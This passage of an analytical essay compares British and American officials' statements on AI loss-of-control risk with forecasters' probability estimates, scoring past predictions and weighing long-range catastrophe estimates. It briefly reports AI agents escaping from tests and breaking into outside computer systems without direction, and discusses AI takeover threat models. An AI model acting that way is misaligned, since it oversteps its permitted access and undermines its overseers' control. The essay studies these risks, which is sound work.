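Burnham's own statements about AI risk changed within 12 weeks. On 9 September, after Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had warned that AI could kill everyone, Burnham told MPs that AI posed national security risks but could also help keep the country safer, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. On 30 November he told them that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". He had the same job and faced similar questions both times, so lower political pressure can't explain the difference.

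His incentives may have changed, though. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. A leader seeking an agreement has a reason to stress the danger it would address. But he was still wary of sounding too worried, telling the committee that it was not "all doom" and that he did not want to be alarmist.

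Darren Jones is the case that best fits political caution. In July, as a minister, he presented AI as a tool for criminals and a huge opportunity. In September, after leaving his Cabinet Office post, he wrote to Burnham and the heads of the UN and the OECD to call for a treaty on superintelligence, LBC reported. But he was responding to that month's warnings from AI researchers, which came after his July remarks. He also took no position on how likely disaster was, writing that the debate ran from "the end of humanity" to "marketing hype" and that governments had to step in either way.

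At his party's conference that month, a journalist asked Kanishka Narayan, who was still the AI minister, about human extinction. *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes him as saying that people in AI companies who are very worried have to be taken seriously. But Narayan thought the steps from today's risks to an existential one were "quite significant and severe". He was more concerned about cyber attacks, and then about biochemical weapons and models that go beyond their instructions. He would probably not have brought up such models himself if he had wanted to hide the possibility of losing control. His priorities match the register's fairly well, which suggests that the register may reflect what he believes.

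### What the Alan Turing Institute meant by "realistic possibility"

On 23 September 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published a report that described the emergence of superintelligent systems within five years as a "realistic possibility", according to NDTV. Superintelligent here means exceeding human abilities at almost all important cognitive tasks. British intelligence analysts use "realistic possibility" to mean a 40–50% chance.

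The writers probably didn't intend that meaning. Neither NDTV nor Qazinform's *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks* mentions the yardstick. Qazinform also quotes the writers using the phrase a second time, when they describe a "broad consensus" that there is a "realistic possibility of catastrophic AI risk" in the short to medium term. In the yardstick's sense, this would mean that people widely agree on a nearly even chance of catastrophe. They don't. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave 0.3% by 2030, and even the AI-safety leaders gave a median of 25% by 2100 for extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause. In that sentence, "realistic possibility" must mean something like "a possibility we should take seriously".

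The five-year claim is harder to dismiss because, like a formal assessment, it has an event and a deadline. People at the institute also know how security officials write, since it houses the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, whose purpose is to inform British security policy (CETaS, *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, 2023). Even so, a reader should record the claim as a warning without a number unless the writers confirm that they used the yardstick.

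NDTV's opening sentence turned the institute's claim about superintelligence into a realistic possibility that humans would lose control of superintelligent machines within five years, which is a different event. If the chance of superintelligence were 45% and superintelligence had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total chance of catastrophe would be about 2%, a likelihood score of 3 on the British scale. With the 70% that one Samotsvety forecaster used for a million deaths, it would be about 32%, a score of 5. Even if the institute's phrase is read as a number, the likelihood of a catastrophe is still largely undetermined.

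The institute's report can tell us only a limited amount about political caution, because the institute does not speak for the government. NDTV described the institute as set up to manage AI developments in Britain, but it is a research institute. The 2023 CETaS report, for example, states that its views are those of its authors. The institute also plans a large research programme on the security risks of transformative AI, so it has its own reason to emphasise them.

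Its list of priorities is still useful to compare with the register, because its researchers work close to government but don't have to agree a text with ministers. They named cyberattacks, democratic instability, chemical and biological misuse, AI misalignment and loss of meaningful human control. The register has entries related to the first three but none for the last two.

### The survey of American officials

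*Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026), an article on the American news site Nextgov, reported how worried national security specialists were about people losing control of AI. The 10% figure comes from a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), the think tank that published the seven warning signs of loss of control. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) reported the survey results on 2 September in *AI and the Future of National Security*.

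IST sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and participants' suggestions. Between 30 April and 15 July, 111 people completed the survey, 16 of them in interviews. About 97 were working or had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. They included former under secretaries and retired generals. Nearly half of the 97 had served in the Defense Department, and about 20 in the intelligence agencies, which write the Annual Threat Assessment.

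The researchers asked for the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. Their published figures give these points on the distribution:

| Probability that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Share of respondents at or above it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 87% |
| 15% | about 75% |
| 33% (the median) | about 50% |
| 75% | about 25% |

Answers clustered at the two ends, so few respondents answered near the median of 33%. The wording may be partly responsible, because "outside human control" sets no minimum harm or duration. One respondent could have been thinking of an AI agent that escapes from a test for a weekend, and another of a permanent takeover. Several incidents of AI agents escaping from tests became public in the weeks after the survey closed.

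If the yearly risk is constant, a 10% chance over ten years is about 5.1% over five years, and the median of 33% is about 18%. So 87% of respondents would give the event a likelihood score of at least 4, the score the register gives a severe pandemic. Scoring the event's impact requires knowing how much damage the system does.

Respondents were much less alarmed when the question specified a number of deaths. For an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050, 26% chose a probability of at least 10%, while most chose lower figures, typically between 1% and 5%. A majority put the chance of AI-caused extinction within 50 years below 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median of 2% by 2050 for a disaster about 80 times as deadly. Most of these national security specialists were therefore no more worried than the panel, and perhaps less.

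IST announced that a majority of national security experts see the risk of catastrophe "at or above their tolerance" for pursuing AI leadership (Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026)). The claim rests on the 56 people who gave concrete answers about both the risk and the most they would accept. Of those, 45%, or about 25 people, put the risk in a higher range than their limit. Another 16% chose the same range for both, so their estimate could be slightly above or below their limit. Together, the two groups total 34 people, which is a majority of the 56 but not of all 111 respondents.

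The sample probably leans towards people who worry about AI, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge, and 85% of respondents deal with its risks or opportunities in their jobs. The policy director of the Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, has called for immediate pressure on AI companies to limit recursive self-improvement (Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*). IST's policy is that its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and two of the four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute. These facts make the percentages a poor guide to the views of American officials in general, but dozens of people with government experience still gave figures that no public American assessment contains.

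The respondents' ranking of threats is closer to that of the official documents. Asked for the three greatest threats from AI to national security, 72% included misuse by adversaries and 51% included automated disinformation. Only 39% included people gradually handing over decisions to AI. The intelligence agencies also wrote mostly about rivals and their use of AI. Anonymous respondents had no need to protect anyone's policy, so many national security specialists do appear to worry more about what enemies will do with AI than about AI itself.

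### The president's position

American officials who want to warn about AI in public have a clear reason to be careful. In September 2026, President Donald Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", the Associated Press (2026) reported. He has called talk of AI risks a hoax and argued that slowing American companies would help China, according to Ahmed. The White House has reportedly warned G20 members against new global rules.

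That pressure can't be the whole explanation, because the official silence began earlier. The RAND researchers declined to give a probability for AI in October 2024, before Trump returned to office. The intelligence agencies published their assessment in March 2026, six months before the post about guardrails. Tulsi Gabbard, then Trump's Director of National Intelligence, went further than the written assessment that March when she told senators that machines might act against Americans' interests on their own.

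In its AI strategy of January 2026, quoted by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the Defense Department judged that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The department acknowledges that AI systems may not do what people intend and accepts that risk for the sake of speed. Critics can call this reckless, but the department isn't concealing the danger. An administration that thinks this way has little reason to commission a probability estimate, whatever its officials believe the number would be.

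### Slow institutions or silent ones

The IST survey also asked what the national security community most misunderstands about AI. Respondents most often answered that it underestimates the pace of change. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Others blamed a shortage of technical staff, dependence on companies for information, and the lack of any independent way to test AI systems. One mentioned domestic pressure to deregulate. The question was not about self-censorship, so the answers can't rule it out, but respondents could have said their colleagues were hiding what they knew, and they mostly said their colleagues had not caught up.

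Jade Leung, the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer and then an adviser to the prime minister, made a similar point on the record in May 2026. She said the speed of the technology compared with governments kept her up at night, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

The anonymous answers also suggest that uncertainty keeps people from giving figures even when politics does not. When asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept in return for AI leadership, 24% said they were too uncertain to name a threshold. Only about half of the respondents gave concrete answers to both that question and the one about the chance of a catastrophe. Some may have skipped a question for other reasons. But if about half of a group that works on AI didn't give both figures anonymously, a government department may publish no figure because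 its officials are uncertain too.

The British record is evidence against the idea that governments always play the danger down. Sunak and Burnham, from rival parties, both warned the public about AI, and Burnham published his advisers' letter within a day of its date. The House of Lords Library notes that current and previous governments have both acknowledged the risk of loss of control. Political caution does show in the wording. The library quotes Narayan's statement that loss of control "is taken seriously by many experts", which lets a minister acknowledge the danger without saying how likely the government thinks it is.

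Political caution therefore explains some of the tone, and perhaps the reluctance to publish a number, but this evidence doesn't show that officials privately hold a high estimate. The best evidence would be DSIT's assessment of its loss-of-control scenarios. If the department had rated them as likely and severe while the public register omitted them, there would be a strong case that political caution explains the gap. If it had rated them as very unlikely, Burnham's warning in November would have been more alarming than his officials' assessment.

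## Scoring each side's past predictions

Nobody outside government can check the scores DSIT gave its loss-of-control scenarios, but officials and forecasters have both made public predictions that have since come true or failed. Forecasters have the longer record on AI. The government's record is mostly about other emergencies, especially pandemics. Its few predictions about AI are recent, and most are expressed in words rather than numbers.

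### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she rates at 10% happen about one time in ten. One surprise can't show whether she is, since a person who gives a 2.3% chance to each of 43 unrelated events should expect about one of them to happen. Good calibration also isn't enough to make forecasts useful. Someone who says every morning that the chance of rain is the yearly average will be well calibrated, but her forecasts won't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

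The Brier score rewards forecasters for being calibrated and for making confident predictions that turn out right. If a forecaster gives an event probability *p*, the score is (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it doesn't. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst score, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for top school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had given this a 2.3% chance, which scores (1 − 0.023)², or 0.95. The domain experts had given it 8.6%, which scores 0.84. If AI had fallen short, the scores would have been 0.0005 and 0.007. A very low forecast therefore gets almost no penalty if the event doesn't happen and nearly the maximum if it does.

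*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, gives average scores of 0.111 for superforecasters and 0.145 for the public on one set of questions. Those averages cover many questions, most of them less surprising than the olympiad, so a score of 0.95 on one question is weak evidence about anyone's general skill.

### The tournament's results so far

In September 2025 the organisers published results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that they could score by mid-2025. The questions covered biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

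Four of the AI results came from the olympiad and three standard tests of language models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts). The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI achieved, and a Brier score that treats each result as a yes-or-no event.

| AI result | Superforecasters' probability | Score | Experts' probability | Score |
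|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25% | 0.56 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Average | 9.7% | 0.82 | 24.6% | 0.58 |

On average, both groups scored worse than someone who had answered 50% every time, and the superforecasters scored much worse. But all four scores suffered because language models improved faster than almost anyone expected, so the table shows something closer to one large misjudgement than four separate ones.

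Earlier contests show the same misjudgement. Between 2021 and 2023 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI test scores, and experts and superforecasters both guessed too low. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the superforecasters missed by the widest margin. By the second year the machine-learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters' guesses were still too low. Steinhardt's own predictions and those of the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, were the best calibrated. The Metaculus result suggests that people without specialist credentials can forecast AI progress reasonably well.

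The tournament's participants made the opposite mistake on climate technology, where they expected too much progress. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million, 60 times the actual amount.

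In both fields, the experts expected more change than the superforecasters did, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology. The two groups of experts were largely different people, but the pattern could mean that specialists tend to be optimistic about how fast their own field will progress, and that this optimism happened to be more accurate for AI.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could be due to chance. Both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile.

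Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The organisers point out that many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which suits such rules. The groups' medians were about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat the trend rule. The medians' advantage over individuals is a good reason to prefer a panel's median to the estimate of one prominent person, such as Dario Amodei or Evan Hubinger, however well informed.

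The organisers also checked whether participants who did best on these questions held different views about the long run. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of extinction and catastrophe risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

### Forecasts made in 2025 and 2026

The institute's newer expert panel has a shorter record, but some of its forecasts already look low. In late 2025 the institute asked the panel how well the best AI system would do in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. The median expert said 14%, rising to 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

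A reader's comment below the article makes this apparent five years of progress in a few weeks less dramatic. The hard set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved one each, but not the same one, for a total of three between them. With so few problems, a system that could solve a third of such problems in the long run would often score anywhere from about 20% to 45%. The panel's forecast was too low, but it is hard to tell by how much from one small test.

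The survey's forecasts of AI's "time horizon" are a better check. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of software task a model can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. In April 2026 the best model had an 80% chance of success on tasks of about an hour and a half. Experts predicted that this would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters predicted 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that on 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. That was already above the public's year-end forecast of 3 hours.

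The experts' forecast implied that the horizon would double about every seven months. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it had been doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that rate the horizon would have reached nearly six hours by December. The panel had evidently expected a slowdown, and was wrong for the first few weeks.

Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the panel's experts and superforecasters both raised their expectations of how much AI will have changed society by 2040. The superforecasters raised theirs about twice as much as the experts did. One would hope to see this from people whose forecasts had been too low.

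In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests reading a company leader's "six months" as six to 18 months. He isn't a neutral judge, because he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, but he also judged his own numerical forecasts too slow.

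Forecasters sometimes guess too high. In a survey about 2025, they predicted that AI would score close to 90% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best scores ended the year at roughly 80%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The survey's combined forecasts were about right on test scores, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. One-year forecasts by people who volunteer for an AI survey seem to do better than three-year forecasts by generalists, but the questions differ too much to say how much of the difference is due to the people and how much to the shorter time span.

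### How to test a register

A register can be scored in the same way, at least in principle. Suppose officials rate twenty independent risks at 5–25% over the same period. If the ratings are right, we should expect between one and five of the risks to occur (20 × 5% = 1 and 20 × 25% = 5).

Chance makes the test weaker than it looks. If all twenty risks had a 5% probability, there would be a 36% probability that none happened. If all had a 25% probability, nine or more would happen about 4% of the time. So at least nine would have to happen before anyone could say with much confidence that officials had rated the risks too low. For the lowest band, below 0.2%, a tester would need at least 500 risks to expect a single event.

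The test also has practical problems. The risks aren't independent, since one storm can cause a flood and a power cut. Officials rate a severe scenario, so whoever scores the ratings has to decide whether a smaller flood or a shorter outage counts. Officials also rewrite scenarios between editions and rate accidents and attacks over different periods. And the test covers only the dangers they chose to list, so a register could get a perfect score even if it omitted the most important emergency.

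Two outside reviews of the British system dealt mainly with how officials build and use their scenarios. The Royal Academy of Engineering delivered the first external review of the NSRA in September 2021, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by Baroness Hallett, reported on the country's preparedness in July 2024.

### The register's record on pandemics

From 2005 until Covid-19 arrived, British risk assessments consistently described an influenza pandemic as the most serious civil emergency facing the country. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, his department's first briefing for him put the chance of a pandemic at 3% a year, based on three pandemics in the 20th century, with a reasonable worst case of 750,000 deaths (Hallett, 2024, *Module 1*).

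That likelihood holds up fairly well. There were two pandemics between 2005 and 2020, swine flu in 2009 and Covid-19. At 3% a year, the probability of two or more in those 16 years was about 8%, which only weakly suggests that the rate was too low. The briefing's two figures fit together less well, because the 3% counted every pandemic of the century, mild or severe, while the 750,000 deaths described an extreme one, which must be rarer.

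The serious error was in a second scenario, for a new infectious disease other than influenza. In 2014 and again in 2019, officials put its toll at 200 deaths and 2,000 casualties. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, about a thousand times the estimated deaths. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic."

The 200 deaths came from the 2002–2003 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus that health authorities contained. In 2013 an expert committee had advised that a new disease of this kind was likely, but said it could not estimate the likelihood or impact more precisely. The health department nevertheless based its worst case on SARS alone. Planners concluded that a disease other than influenza would not spread far enough to become a pandemic. They had a large scenario for influenza and a small one for every other kind of virus.

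Hallett listed this reliance on a single pandemic scenario as the first of five flaws. Officials had also planned to cope with mass illness instead of preventing it, neglected how one emergency can set off others, overlooked who would be most vulnerable, and failed to connect their assessment to a plan. Editions of the assessment from 2008 to 2019 repeatedly stated that the department had a national plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked for the plan, never received it, and was not satisfied that it had ever existed.

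Hallett rejected some witnesses' claim that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an event that nobody could have foreseen, because SARS and a related virus, MERS, had already shown what coronaviruses could do. The officials' best defence came from Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit responsible and said it didn't have the capacity to write several scenarios for each risk. Experts across the Western world had also advised that influenza was the greatest danger. Hallett accepted that both existing scenarios belonged in the assessment, but she objected to leaving out a third.

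Her findings need some allowance for hindsight. Because inquiries follow disasters, a single failure can't show how often officials are wrong. It does show how they can be wrong, and their treatment of AI looks uncomfortably similar. In 2019 they scored one version of a danger thoroughly and assumed the other would stay small. The 2026 register covers AI as a tool for attackers but has no scored scenario in which a system acts outside its operators' control.

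The Inquiry also revealed that in 2014 and 2016 officials excluded risks with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening over five years. In 2019 the cut-off was 1 in 100,000 over the next one to two years. The 2022 superforecasters gave an AI catastrophe a 0.01% chance by 2030, which works out at about 1 in 16,000 over five years or 1 in 40,000 over two, so even their estimate was above both cut-offs. Officials also required a scenario to be informative and representative enough to plan with, so meeting the cut-off would not have guaranteed that AI was included. But if officials still use similar cut-offs, rarity is a poor reason to exclude it.

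Hallett, the Royal Academy of Engineering and Oliver Letwin, a former minister responsible for resilience, all wanted officials to give likelihood less weight when setting priorities. Letwin argued that very unlikely events will still have huge effects if they occur. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended replacing single worst cases with a wider range of scenarios. Officials had already added more general pandemic scenarios in 2022, and the UK government says it has since strengthened the national assessment and opened it to more outside challenge.

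### Official forecasts about AI

The National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government body that advises on cyber attacks, has made the clearest official predictions about AI. In January 2024 it wrote that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years. That period has ended, and the evidence broadly fits the forecast. In 2025, for example, criminals used an AI tool to extort money from public bodies. But the forecast deserves limited credit, because it didn't specify how large the increase had to be and few people would have bet against it.

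The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, made a riskier prediction, calling the development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027". On the official yardstick, "unlikely" means about 25–35%. At the midpoint, the forecast will score 0.49 if such attacks appear in time and 0.09 if they don't. Even 0.49 would be far better than the superforecasters' 0.95 on the olympiad, because "unlikely" gives the event a higher probability than most readers would guess.

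It is debatable whether the event has happened. In 2026, AI agents broke into outside computer systems without anyone directing them to, which looks very much like what the NCSC had thought unlikely. A defender of the forecast could reply that these attacks weren't "advanced" in the sense intended, or that nobody developed them as weapons. The NCSC didn't define either term precisely enough to settle the dispute, and "to 2027" could mean the start or the end of that year.

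The next sentence of the assessment has proved less accurate. The NCSC wrote, "Skilled cyber actors will need to remain in the loop," without a probability word. But elsewhere it correctly warned that technical surprise was "likely".

AISI's measurements show how quickly an official estimate can go out of date. It estimates the length of cyber tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long an expert would need. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI cut its estimate of how long this length takes to double from eight months to 4.7, which raised the implied growth over a year from about 2.8-fold to about 5.9-fold. Two newer models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then went well beyond both trends.

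AISI warns that its curve is "not a future prediction", so it would be unfair to score the eight-month figure as a failed forecast. Still, a planner who extended the curve would have been badly wrong within months, in the same direction as the superforecasters. Leaving out each model in turn gives between 4.1 and 5 months, so the revised figure doesn't depend on any one model. The newest models are harder to measure because they completed almost every long task, and only six tasks in the set take experts eight hours or more. AISI also limits how much computing each model may use, so its results understate what the models can do.

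AISI's more realistic tests support the same conclusion. A later version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, and a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. But these networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them. AISI doesn't claim that the results carry over to well-defended systems.

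### A record on progress and a record on catastrophe

Nearly all of these records concern how capable AI would become. Superforecasters and officials have mostly underestimated how fast it would improve, and AI experts have done so to a lesser degree. Extrapolating from recent results has been hard to beat. The record is decent evidence for trusting the experts' timetable more than the superforecasters'.

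Accurate predictions of AI test scores don't show who is right about how many people AI will kill. A forecaster could have predicted every score correctly and still be wrong about whether companies will deploy dangerous systems carelessly, whether governments will step in, or whether an attack could spread worldwide. The simple rules don't help either. "Nothing will change" was an accurate forecast of pandemics every year from 2010 to 2019, but it failed in 2020.

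The Brier score also barely distinguishes between very low probabilities. The tournament's superforecasters gave an AI catastrophe by 2030 a 0.01% chance, and its experts gave it 0.35%. If none happens, the experts' score will be about 0.00001 worse than the superforecasters', roughly one ten-thousandth of the experts' advantage on the olympiad question. Even if the experts' figure were exactly right, a catastrophe would occur on average only once in about 290 periods of that length, or some 2,300 years.

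Superforecasters earned their reputation over much shorter periods. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that they could judge events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AI systems have since matched them on short-range questions. Yet the four AI models on the institute's dashboard gave a 12.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, about five times the superforecasters' figure, so a good short-range record evidently doesn't always come with a low estimate.

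The next large set of tournament questions will come due in 2030. One, again about AI progress, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligence, will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Other questions are closer to the disasters that governments list in risk registers. Participants forecast how many international health emergencies would each kill at least 10,000 people (both groups expected about two) and whether a nuclear weapon would cause significant casualties. The results will be the first evidence of how well the tournament's participants judge disasters, though on a scale far below the death of a tenth of humanity.

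## Weighing long-range estimates that cannot yet be scored

The tournament's questions for 2030 will show who understood the next few years better, but they won't settle the estimates for 2100. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, pointed out in 2023 that if AI has not wiped us out by 2100, we will have learned very little about whether 3% or 0.4% was the better estimate of the risk. Both groups expected survival, one with 97% probability and the other with 99.6%. Anyone who wants to choose between the estimates now has to compare the reasons behind them.

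### Reasons to prefer the lower estimates

Every past prediction of the end of the world has failed, which is a good reason to be suspicious of each new one. But we can't treat those failures as an ordinary base rate (how often something has happened in the past), because a correct prediction of extinction would have left nobody to record it. Disasters with survivors are a fairer test. According to Alexander, Genghis Khan's conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of humanity, but over decades, and he doubts that anything in recorded history was fast and deadly enough to count as a catastrophe in the tournament.

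An AI catastrophe also requires several steps. Someone has to build a sufficiently capable system, the system has to do something very harmful, people have to fail to stop it, and the harm has to spread across the world. If there were six such steps, each with a 50% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of catastrophe would be about 1.6%. Bates also arrived at about 1.6% by multiplying uncertain steps together in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for a forecasting contest.

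The result depends heavily on the inputs. With an 80% chance at each step, the total would be 26%. It also depends on how we average the estimates of people who disagree about a step. If one expert says 50% and another says 0.5%, the ordinary mean is about 25%, but the geometric mean (the square root of the two numbers multiplied together) is 5%. One reader of *Dissolving AI Risk*, the version of the essay on an online forum, commented that Bates had been far too confident that the geometric mean was the right choice.

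Worried experts reply that survival also takes many steps. If ten companies each have a 99% chance of keeping their systems under control, the chance that all ten succeed is only about 90%. Counting steps therefore favours neither side until we know whether one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe or one success is enough to prevent it.

Sceptics also expect societies to react to warnings, and some worried experts partly agree. In a 2023 study described below, three of the worried participants lowered their estimates, one of them from 60% to 30%, because governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously. But warnings don't always work, as Britain's pandemic planning after SARS showed.

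Self-selection is another reason to shade the experts' figures down, but it doesn't tell us how far.

### Reasons to prefer the higher estimates

Base rates work best when the future resembles the past. Alexander noticed that the tournament's experts and superforecasters gave similar answers wherever they had good data. Centuries of records suggest about a 20% chance of a major natural plague by 2100, and both groups lowered this, to 8% and 4%, presumably because medicine has improved. They also nearly agreed about global warming. They disagreed much more about AI, which has no such records, so the superforecasters' skill at finding and adjusting base rates may help them less there.

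Worried experts often compare the arrival of AI to the arrival of humans instead. Large mammals died out on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, appeared. On this view, unlike earlier technologies, AI could become an agent that pursues its own goals, and we can learn little about that possibility from the history of electricity or the internet.

One sceptic answered that people have never bothered to exterminate cockroaches, so a powerful AI might not bother to exterminate us. The worried side argues that extinction doesn't require any such intention, because an AI could destroy what people need to live while pursuing something else. The animal comparison shows that a more capable species can be dangerous to others, but not how likely AI is to have goals that conflict with ours.

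Superforecasters have underestimated AI progress, which suggests that any danger will come sooner than they expected. This is weaker evidence that the danger is greater, because most of the tournament's participants already expected human-level AI by 2100 and disagreed mainly about what would happen afterwards.

The lack of an official probability shouldn't count for either side because, as the RAND researchers warned, low confidence is not the same as low probability.

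### Whether governments should use these numbers at all

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should disregard the estimates on both sides. They object to using the numbers in public policy, where a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification.

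Narayanan and Kapoor describe three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can count past accidents. An astronomer can use a model to estimate the rate of large asteroid impacts from thousands of observed small ones. A forecaster without data or a model can point to a good track record. They think all three fail for human extinction from AI, because it has no close precedent and no accepted model, and they see no reason why skill at predicting elections should carry over to it.

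A track record can hide large errors about rare events. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of everything, but one never gives an answer below 1%. Under the Brier score, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster came out ahead. Someone could therefore have an excellent record and still say 1% when the true probability is one in a million.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most of the errors are overestimates. They blame self-selection and a common scoring rule, the logarithmic score, which gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0% for an event that then happens. A forecaster unsure between 0.01% and 1% therefore has a reason to choose the higher figure.

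The argument about track records is weaker for larger estimates. If a forecaster often gave a 12% chance to events that had almost no chance of happening, we would notice fairly quickly. If 36 independent events each had a 12% chance, there would be only about a 1% chance that none of them happened. But a forecaster could be perfectly calibrated on the questions that have been scored and still be wrong about AI.

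Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus and previously for the Forecasting Research Institute, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). She argues that officials can't avoid making estimates, because calling a risk "negligible" is itself a forecast, though a vague one that readers will interpret in different ways. Ezra Karger similarly said on 80,000 Hours that people at hearings on AI risk assume it is large enough to matter and rarely state their starting figure.

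Hickman also disputes the idea that forecasting fails for unusual events. In December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. They had raised it to 70% by 11 February 2022, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying Russia would not invade. The invasion began on 24 February. This is good evidence for forecasting wars a few months ahead, when troops are visible at a border, but much weaker evidence for forecasts about AI in 2100.

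Her best argument is that numbers show how evidence would change people's minds. She imagines one person who puts the risk from AI at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. They then see AI help someone carry out a cyber attack that cuts off America's electricity for a day. The first person had given such an attack a 1% chance and raises their estimate of the risk to one in a thousand. The second had given it an 80% chance and raises theirs only to 10.2%.

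However, the first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the stated figure. This mistake supports Hickman's case, because we could not have spotted it if both people had used words instead of numbers.

Aryeh Englander, a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, objected that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is itself a long-range prediction about AI. If nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they can know that a policy would raise it.

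Another reader pointed out that if we were certain to deflect any asteroid heading for Earth, the chance of a deadly impact would be close to zero, but cancelling the deflection programme for that reason would be a mistake. A low forecast for AI may likewise assume that people will work hard on safety. A government deciding whether to fund that work needs to know the risk with and without it, but most surveys collect only one figure.

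I think Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the 3% estimate is too unreliable to justify an expensive restriction by itself. But they haven't shown that officials would do better without numbers, since officials would still have to decide how much the danger matters.

### What happened when the two sides argued

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the 2023 study to find out why people disagree about AI risk. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. The study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and others in the effective altruism movement recommended the concerned participants.

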